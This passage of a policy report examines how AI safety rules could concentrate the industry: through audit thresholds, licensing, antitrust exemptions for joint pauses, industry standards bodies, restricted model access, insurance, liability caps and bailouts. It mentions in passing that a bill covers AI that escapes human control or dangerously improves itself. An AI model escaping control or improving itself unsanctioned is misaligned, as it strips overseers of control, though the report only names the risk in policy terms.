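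| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously |

Under these thresholds, a company with revenue of $100 million that had spent $300 million on AI in three years would not need the audit. If it had spent $1 billion, it would need one, and a $20 million audit would cost 20% of its revenue. But three yearly audits would cost $60 million, only 6% of its AI spending. Investors often fund young AI companies, so spending is a better guide than revenue to what these companies can afford. A company that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $60 million. The cost of building a frontier model keeps out far more competitors than an audit at this price would.

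Thresholds can also discourage smaller developers from growing. A developer that has spent $990 million, just under the threshold, has a reason to stop there unless growing is worth more to it than the $20 million a year the duties would cost. If it stops, the companies already above the threshold face one fewer serious competitor. Adding the duties gradually would weaken the incentive to stop.

A company's size is also only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are, because a company that gives away a very capable model may have hardly any revenue. California's SB 53 deals with this by keeping some duties for every developer that meets its computing threshold. According to an analysis from the California Assembly, developers that also have revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework, while the rest have to publish a lighter transparency report. A federal draft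 that FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws doesn't count a company as a frontier developer until its revenue passes $50 million. Under that draft, a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell could train a frontier model and avoid the duties. A generous exemption reduces concentration, but it may leave in place the risk that the rules are meant to reduce.

Licences could be harder on newcomers than audits are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. An established company can keep selling its old model while it waits. A newcomer whose only model is awaiting approval has no income, so a long delay could ruin it even if the regulator never refuses a licence.

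### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, measured how a costly rule affected competition in another part of the technology industry. The rule was the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The researchers tracked which outside vendors some 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors.

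One week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Economists usually measure concentration by adding the squares of market shares. For example, three vendors with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% score 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the smallest leaves and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the score rises to about 0.53. In the study, much of the 17% increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

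The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, the group regulators were watching most closely. This is decent evidence that a protective rule can favour large companies, at least for a while, though the effect can fade.

The mechanism may differ from the one in the audit example. Websites chose which vendors to drop, perhaps because they trusted a famous company to follow the law. Small vendors could lose business that way even if compliance cost them nothing. Something similar could happen in AI if a hospital responsible for its supplier's mistakes buys only from the best-known developers. In that case, exempting small developers from audits would not help them and might make nervous customers trust them less.

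### Letting rivals slow down together

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground, which is why Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so. If all the leading developers pause together, none falls behind the others. But competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, because such agreements can be very profitable.

Suppose that three developers together sell 100 million units of AI work a month at $10 each, and that their next models would push the price down to $6. If they agree to delay those models for six months, their customers pay $2.4 billion more, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. A joint delay is both useful for safety and profitable because no rival releases its model early.

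On 23 July 2026, two senators proposed an exemption from antitrust law for AI security. Senator Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presented it mainly as a defence against *distillation*, in which a foreign laboratory sends an American model millions of queries and trains its own model on the answers. But the bill itself, Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers AI that helps to make weapons, escapes human control or dangerously improves itself. It would let companies share information about these risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI.

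The bill has safeguards. Before companies begin a joint delay, they have to describe the risk and the planned restriction to the Justice Department in writing. If sued, they have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action served another purpose. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the listed security risks overall. This test covers some countervailing risks, but concentration of control is not on the list, so an agreement that made cyberattacks less likely while entrenching three companies would pass.

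Other parts of the bill are looser than its sponsors' description. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal. But the sentence in the bill that rules these out applies only to sharing information, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. A court might still reject a price-fixing deal because its purpose was not security. An agreement to withhold models from a certain type of customer would be harder to judge, because it could be both a boycott and a sincere precaution.

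The companies' notices would also stay secret. Customers and smaller rivals could still sue over conduct that the exemption did not cover, but they would first have to find out about it. Under the bill, companies wouldn't have to wait for approval, and their agreements wouldn't need an end date. An earlier version had more oversight. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), from June, would also have sent the notices to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, and let either agency go to court over unreasonable anticompetitive acts.

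AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill at one point in the year.

Lawyers disagree about whether developers need an antitrust exemption. An article in Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that fear of antitrust cases already deters companies from working together to defend against distillation, and that getting an opinion from the antitrust agencies often takes months. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replies that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

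Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance could help. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and doesn't say who gave which answer, so this is not a poll of the profession. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that a Supreme Court decision arguably stops the agencies from weighing a gain in safety against a loss of competition. If so, guidance alone may not protect a joint pause that restricts competition.

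### Who would write the standards?

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He expected AI companies to provide most of the money, because testing the strongest models takes expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

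Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. Its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has yet explained how the new body would enforce its standards.

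According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, the body would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its founders don't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-weight developers at first, but could do so once those developers' models became capable enough. They have not decided who may join. Some people in the industry fear that rivals, particularly open-weight developers, will have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

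Even a sensible safety standard could exclude open-weight developers. Suppose a standards body required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply easily, but an open-weight developer could not, because other people would already have copies. The standard would reduce a real danger, but it would also remove a group of competitors. If only companies that run their own servers wrote the standard, they might not look very hard for an alternative.

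The comparison with FINRA also leaves out the government's role. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also cite the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this oversight.

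On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), wrote to the Senate that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. At least four of the other groups that signed, including Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, had endorsed the antitrust exemption in July. The two positions are compatible, because a group can want rival companies to be free to warn one another about a danger without wanting them to decide how much danger is acceptable.

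### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had applied the term to the legislation that Amodei proposed in November. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for both stricter rules and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a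 ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows real leadership.

These accusations are mostly about motive, which is weak evidence here. Seat belt makers gain from seat belt laws, but those laws still saved lives. The critics may have interests too, since Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez accuses. Stronger evidence of capture would be a rule that costs rivals a lot and reduces little risk, or one that exempts the people who wrote it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is a poor example of capture because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. The secrecy of the notices in the antitrust bill is better evidence of a problem, whatever the sponsors intended. So is the membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group for sharing safety information, which has no start-ups, according to Just Security.

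In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but objects to letting the industry decide how fast AI should develop. He notes that Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out, which would add costs for its rivals but few for itself. Almost any company that takes a precaution early would gain the same advantage if the precaution became mandatory, even if the company had good reasons for taking it. This advantage is a reason for lawmakers to check whether a cheaper test would work as well, but not a reason to reject the test.

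Karpf objects to the incentives of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices. He expects them to earn far less than the engineers beside them and eventually to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He argues that bank supervisors can do similar work because the law forces banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. Without such legal backing, he thinks evaluators will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

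According to the Chinese account, people planning the standards body had discussed Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser. She founded METR, which evaluates the companies that would set up the body. Another candidate, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's own AI testing centre. The planners had not yet contacted everyone on their list. These overlaps show how few experts there are to choose from, though they don't prove that anyone's judgement is biased.

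Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf's position. Karpf was responding to Amodei's September essay, in which Anthropic promised to admit evaluators voluntarily. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require developers to admit evaluators and would let the government block risky training. The companies can also say that self-regulation was their second choice. According to the Chinese account, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

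Several lawmakers would give the government the final say. Hashim and colleagues report that a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let federal officials limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. This would answer Karpf's question about who should set the pace, but it would also give whoever runs the government a great deal of power.

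### Keeping the strongest models back

A precaution can directly concentrate control, even if it doesn't affect costs or competition. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company can still use these models itself, although, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new one for research that makes AI more capable. After that, its researchers could use a better system than the public can buy.

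The case for restricting access depends on the number of users. Suppose that one user in a million would attempt a serious cyberattack with a model, and that the developer's filters stop 99% of these attempts. With 100 million users, 100 people would try and one would succeed. With 10,000 users, the expected number of successes would be 0.0001, and careful vetting could reduce it further.

If the filters stopped 99.99% of attempts instead, the expected number of successes with 100 million users would fall to 0.01. Better safeguards can therefore make concentration less necessary, and a pause that ends when the filters improve does less harm than a permanent restriction. The calculation leaves out the good that users would do with the model, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own software.

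Governments can restrict access too. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

### Should AI companies publish the weaknesses they find?

A developer can also withhold what its models have discovered. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before announcing this publicly. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat.

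Secrecy gives organisations time to protect themselves by switching to newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect these standards, and Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA urged immediate upgrades. Full publication would help outside experts check the findings and might frighten organisations into moving faster, but it would also help attackers at once.

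The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favours careful disclosure, but in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) she opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop while foreign ones continue, the people who know of a weakness may be people who want to exploit it.

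The value of secrecy depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose organisations need 12 months to switch if the method stays secret. If it is published, they need six, but attackers can use it throughout that time. If hostile researchers have a 5% chance each month of finding the method themselves, secrecy exposes organisations for 2.8 months on average. Secrecy leads to less exposure than publication until the monthly chance of rediscovery reaches about 14%. Two companies made findings of this kind at around the same time, which suggests that the chance of rediscovery is not tiny, although they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

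Anthropic and OpenAI chose a compromise, since a public warning can speed up the switch without revealing the method. A few people still have knowledge that could be very valuable to a spy or a thief, and everyone else has to trust them. Independent cryptographers could check the findings confidentially, so that the public would not have to rely only on the companies and the agencies they had told.

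### When concentration becomes a systemic risk

If only a few companies control the strongest AI, many other organisations come to depend on their decisions. In June, a single government order cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. The interruption lasted weeks and caused no reported lasting damage, but a longer one would be much harder on hospitals and banks that had built their work around one model. A supplier, or a government with power over it, can cause such an interruption by changing its mind, even if nothing has broken, which makes this risk different from the failure of a shared safeguard.

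A company with far better AI than anyone else could use it to influence elections, outmanoeuvre regulators or break into rivals' computers. Nobody has shown that a leading developer has done so. The argument for this political danger is based on what such systems could do and on the long history of powerful people who escaped control.

A government can also abuse this concentration, because it has to pressure only two or three companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such informal control "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A chief executive who needs a president's goodwill to release a model may find it hard to refuse when the president asks for a favour.

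Concentration has advantages too. Inspectors can watch three developers more closely than thirty, and three can agree on a pause more easily. Concentration can also arise without safety rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the government's failure to regulate search engines, cloud computing and app stores helped a few technology companies dominate those markets, on which AI developers now depend. Dropping safety rules would not undo that dominance. Ramzanali and Lenhart want one new agency to oversee both safety testing and competition. The agency would at least have to consider how each affects the other.

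Giving vetted universities, smaller companies and allied governments copies of the strongest models would spread control without opening the models to everyone. But if each group had an independent 1% chance of having its copy stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 5% with five groups and 39% with fifty. Letting outsiders use a model on the developer's own computers avoids most of that risk because they never hold a copy. But the developer can still cut them off, so this spreads knowledge of the model more than control over it.

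## Do insurance and expected rescues make AI developers less careful?

Insurance and expected rescues can make AI developers less careful, but insurance can also make them more careful. Much depends on whether developers that take more care pay lower premiums. Other industries provide evidence of both outcomes. There is no good evidence yet that insurance, a cap on liability or the hope of a government rescue has changed a safety decision at an AI company.

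### Why a firm that can't pay takes too little care

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss this year, and a precaution costing $300 million would cut that chance to 0.2%. Society's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. This $800 million reduction is larger than the cost of the precaution, so the developer ought to take it.

But suppose the developer has only $10 billion in assets. A court can order it to pay $100 billion, but it can't lose more than it has. The precaution would cut its own expected loss from $100 million to $20 million. That $80 million saving is less than the precaution's $300 million cost, so the developer declines it. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $37.5 billion to lose, because 0.8% of $37.5 billion is $300 million.

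A law that forced the developer to insure the whole $100 billion could reverse its choice. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost if the premium equals the expected loss, and if the premium is $1 billion whatever the developer does.

| | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $320 million | Declines |
| Full insurance, priced by risk | $1,000 million | $500 million | Accepts |
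| Full insurance, flat price | $1,000 million | $1,300 million | Declines |

Full insurance at a flat price makes a developer less careful than no insurance would. An uninsured developer would still pay $50 million for the same precaution to protect its own assets, but a fully insured one paying a flat price would spend nothing on it. This is an extreme case of moral hazard, because a fully insured company may have nothing left to lose, whereas a driver in a seat belt still has his own body to protect. The table also shows why the law has to compel the developer to insure, since it would not choose to pay $500 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

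Companies seem to take more care when they have to pay for the risks they create. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect, small producers cut their output and did less environmental damage. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after one US state closed its public clean-up fund and owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for leak-prone tanks.

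### Could AI developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion after a disaster, which is roughly the most insurance that any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, unless the disaster scared off their investors. These judgements are already becoming outdated, as Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. They also depend on the size of the disaster, because a company that can survive a $20 billion bill may not survive one for $100 billion.

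Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason developers neglect rare disasters, although his earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) treated it as the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. A start-up that is losing money may also worry more about falling behind this year than about an accident that will probably never happen.

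### When does insurance reduce harm?

Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, but it also gives the insurer a reason to make the company careful. Trout looks for the conditions in which the insurer's influence outweighs the company's weaker incentive, and his historical cases include evidence for both effects. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

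| Type of insurance | What insurers did or what researchers found | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags | Probably less |
| Cars | One study found strong evidence that insurance made drivers less careful | More |
| Large pollution accidents | Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have improved prevention | Less |
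| Small, frequent pollution | Cover had a weak benefit in one study and increased pollution in another | Mixed |
| Claims by employees | Insurers coached employers to avoid lawsuits more than to improve the workplace | Little benefit |
| Cyberattacks | Some insurers required stronger logins, but some hired lawyers who buried damaging findings | Mixed |

The last two rows illustrate what Trout considers the worst failure, in which an insurer makes accidents harder to prove instead of preventing them. Either can be profitable, because a liability insurer loses money when its client loses a lawsuit. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not negligent, leaves less to argue about in court and makes prevention the better investment.

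Insurers also try harder to prevent harm when a single claim could ruin them, and when they have a few large clients they can inspect individually. Specialists do better than general insurers, and *mutuals*, which are owned by their policyholders, tend to do best. Competition can weaken prevention, because a rival can poach a client that the first insurer has paid to make safer. Insurers do badly at prevention when harm takes decades to appear. The asbestos exposures of the 1950s and 1960s led to huge claims long after insurers could have raised the responsible companies' premiums.

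Monitoring can reduce risk a lot when it affects the price of insurance. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer. But he found few studies that could separate the effect of insurance from differences in who buys it, and his framework for firms is based more on theory than on measurement.

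### Nuclear power's liability cap and insurance pool

Trout and other writers on AI liability often cite nuclear power, where accidents are rare but could cost more than any operator owns. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, made them liable for accidents and promised government money for losses above their coverage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the act also capped operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

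Insurers shared the risk of nuclear accidents through a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adds a surcharge where it finds more risk. Its risk ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports. In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover, under which all operators contribute after a major accident at any plant. This gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety, and it allowed the government to phase out its own guarantee.

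The cap reduces the incentive to be careful. If the law limited AI developers' liability to $20 billion, the precaution in the example would save even the richest developer only $160 million, so the developer would not take it. A reactor's owner could also lose the reactor in a meltdown, but a developer whose model harms strangers may keep all its computers.

The effect on reactor safety is hard to determine. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened even though the pool already covered the operator. Afterwards the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer that accepts only the Institute's members and uses the Institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout calls the result unusually effective self-regulation, but he credits it partly to the shock of the accident and to a government regulator that can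 take away an operator's licence, so the improvement is weak evidence that insurance alone makes reactors safer.

The operators' shared interest in their reputation also had a downside. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

Insurers have had their clearest success in estimating the danger. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a nuclear reactor. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

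### Proposals for AI insurance

Existing business insurance policies probably cover many of the small losses that AI causes, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. New firms sell insurance specifically for such losses, while some established insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Very large losses are mostly uninsured, because policies cap the payout on each claim and usually exclude warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure.

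Trout wants governments to make the few leading developers insure against named catastrophes for at least $2 billion each. A developer could not use its own insurer, which would have no independent reason to challenge it. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they refused, force the insurance industry to form a pool. He expects little from a law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accident, because insurers would compete on price, wait for claims to come in and exclude the disasters that matter most.

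*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers another model, the layered cover of the Paris Convention on nuclear liability. It describes at least €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from several governments together. The paper warns that lawyers would dispute what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have. A reactor accident is much easier to recognise than a gradual loss caused by thousands of AI agents from different companies.

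Even Trout's $2 billion is small compared with the losses he wants to prevent. In the example, the premium on that much cover would fall by only $16 million if the developer took the $300 million precaution. The insurer would therefore have to encourage the precaution mainly by refusing to cover developers that skipped it. But the insurer also has only $2 billion at stake, so its own reason to insist on the precaution is weak. A mutual insurer owned by the developers might insist anyway, because a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all of them. Trout thinks companies' safety efforts stop responding much to potential losses above a certain size. If so, a high limit would do little harm.

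Pricing is the other difficulty. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects that they would refuse to sell more than $500 million of cover without pressure from the government. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If they can't, premiums will depend on things such as a company's size and industry, and taking a precaution won't lower a developer's premium. Trout replies that such premiums would at least discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely.

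Insurers do better with dangers they have thought about. Before 2000, they knew about the Y2K bug, excluded it from many policies and urged clients to repair their systems. Before 11 September 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. For this reason, Trout wants insurers to search systematically for new dangers. His plan would probably give one insurer a monopoly, which makes the search more important, since no leading developer's premium would reflect a danger that insurer missed.

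### What is the "Greenspan put"?

A company may also expect the government to protect it even if it has bought no insurance. The best-known example comes from financial markets, where this kind of protection is compared to a *put*, an option to sell an asset at a fixed price. If you own a share worth $100 and a put that lets you sell it for $80, the most you can lose in a crash is $20 plus the price of the put.

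Traders began to talk about a "Greenspan put" because they believed the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan would cut interest rates whenever share prices fell sharply. After the crash of October 1987, the Fed had promised to supply cash, and it cut rates three times in the autumn of 1998, when a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. Unlike the options that the Fed sold to bond dealers in 1999, this put had no price, limit or expiry date. Investors who believed in it had a reason to take more risk.

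There is good evidence that the Fed responds to falling share prices. In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that, since the mid-1990s, these falls have predicted easier monetary policy. Records of the Fed's meetings suggest that officials mainly feared that shareholders who had lost money would spend less, which would hurt the economy. Officials knew that easing policy might encourage risk-taking, but this seems to have had little influence on their decisions.

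It is harder to show that investors took more risk because they expected help, since they were also excited about new technology. The put was also a poor guarantee. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001, yet by October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost more than three quarters of its peak value.

The "Greenspan put" is investors' expectation that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates when markets fall sharply. A similar expectation about AI might make it easier for developers to raise money and encourage them to build too many data centres. That kind of rescue would not compensate the victims of an accident, so the Greenspan put is a better reason to worry about overinvestment in AI than about careless safety testing.

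### Are AI companies becoming too important to fail?

A company is "too important to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that a government can't credibly refuse to rescue it. Trout calls the carelessness that expecting a rescue may cause *charity hazard*. He thinks charity hazard in AI would require a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry the government considers vital. He judges that AI increasingly meets the second condition.

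The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 explains how trouble in the AI industry could spread. It describes the industry's financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, a chip maker may, for example, invest in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

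The Bank of England expects AI-related bonds from the biggest cloud companies to exceed $305 billion this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports a broader figure of just over $4 trillion. This total, which is not a forecast of losses, adds the debts of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to their leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment.

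Given these figures, a government might want to step in, but they aren't evidence that it would. The Bank also reports that swings in AI share prices had so far spread little to other markets and that the British financial system had held up. It adds that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. A government may therefore be unable to afford the rescue a developer is counting on.

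The question of a government rescue became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the company's borrowing to build data centres. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, treats this as proof that the industry wants a rescue and notes that OpenAI also asked the White House for tax credits and loans. But Friar said within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that it did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other developers would replace any that failed.

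Sacks's argument works if one developer fails through its own mistakes. It is weaker if several developers fail together because they depend on the same lenders, chip makers and expectations of future profit. The government might then let shareholders lose their money but still protect the lenders.

Ties between the government and the industry have since become closer. OpenAI considered giving the US government 5% of the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026), and Altman has called this the best way to share the benefits of AI. Kyrylenko objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) that such stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. Such stakes would also give the government a reason to keep a company from failing, and perhaps to regulate it less strictly, because strict rules could reduce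 the value of the government's shares.

Campaigners want politicians to commit to refusing AI bailouts before a crisis occurs. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry in all circumstances, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for it. Such a promise would be hard to keep in a crisis that put jobs and pensions at risk.

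Some protection may take effect without a new decision. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private lenders own many AI-related assets, and that many of these lenders' parent companies also own life insurers. If bad loans ruined such an insurer, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders, not AI developers. But a lender that can pass its worst loans to an insurer with this protection has less reason to ask whether a data centre will ever make money.

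### Financial rescue and protection from liability

A rescue from debt and a limit on liability affect safety differently. Suppose a developer has $200 billion and faces the same choice as before. It could pay for the whole $100 billion loss, so the precaution saves it $800 million and it takes the precaution.

If the company expects the government to rescue it only when AI shares crash, the precaution still saves it the same amount, because the rescue does not cover accidents. But if it expects the government to pay 70% of the victims' losses after an accident, the precaution saves it only $240 million, so it does not take the precaution. Trout notes that a government can also relieve a company without bailing it out, by cleaning up after a disaster or compensating the victims itself. He found that such help was quite limited after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010. He also thinks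 an AI disaster could lead to harsh new rules instead of a rescue.

A purely financial rescue could even improve safety. Trout cites studies in which companies under financial pressure had less safe products or more workplace injuries, so a developer with secure funding might spend longer on testing. It might just as easily use the money to build faster. Incentives also depend on the rescue's terms. If a rescue repays lenders but wipes out shareholders, the shareholders still have a reason to avoid failure, but the lenders have less reason to ask about safety.

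Researchers could use bond prices to judge whether investors expect a rescue. If a developer could borrow at lower interest rates than equally risky companies, and the gap widened whenever officials hinted at support, its lenders would seem to be counting on the government. To learn whether this made the developer less careful, researchers would also need to check whether it then cut its testing or released models sooner than rivals without the same prospect of help.

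The best evidence that a liability cap makes a developer less careful would be the company's own calculations. If it rejected a precaution after counting only the damages it could be made to pay, but would have accepted it after counting the whole harm, the cap changed the decision. For insurance, researchers could check whether developers adopted safeguards they had previously refused once an insurer demanded them. They would also have to count accidents as well as lawsuits, because lawsuits could fall just because the insurer hired better lawyers.

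## How can policymakers anticipate second-order effects?

Policymakers can work out who has a reason to respond to a safety measure, how large the response would have to be for the measure to do net harm, and what evidence should make them change course, even though they cannot foresee every response. American and European rules already call for parts of this analysis. But the analysis delays the protection a rule would provide, and opponents can prolong the delay by asking for more studies.

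### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the target risk precisely enough to tell later whether it has fallen. "Unsafe AI" is too vague, but investigators can count cases in which attackers used a chatbot to write malicious software.
2. List the people, firms and states that will notice the measure, and what each would gain by changing its behaviour.
3. Estimate the harm from each response, along with any good side effects.
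4. Compare the measure with other designs and with doing nothing.
5. Choose warning signs, and record their level before the measure starts.
6. Fix a date for a review, and say which results would lead to a change or an end.

Evidence from road safety suggests that when policymakers list how people might respond to a precaution, they should look hardest at those who can see the protection, gain by taking more risk, and leave others to bear the harm.

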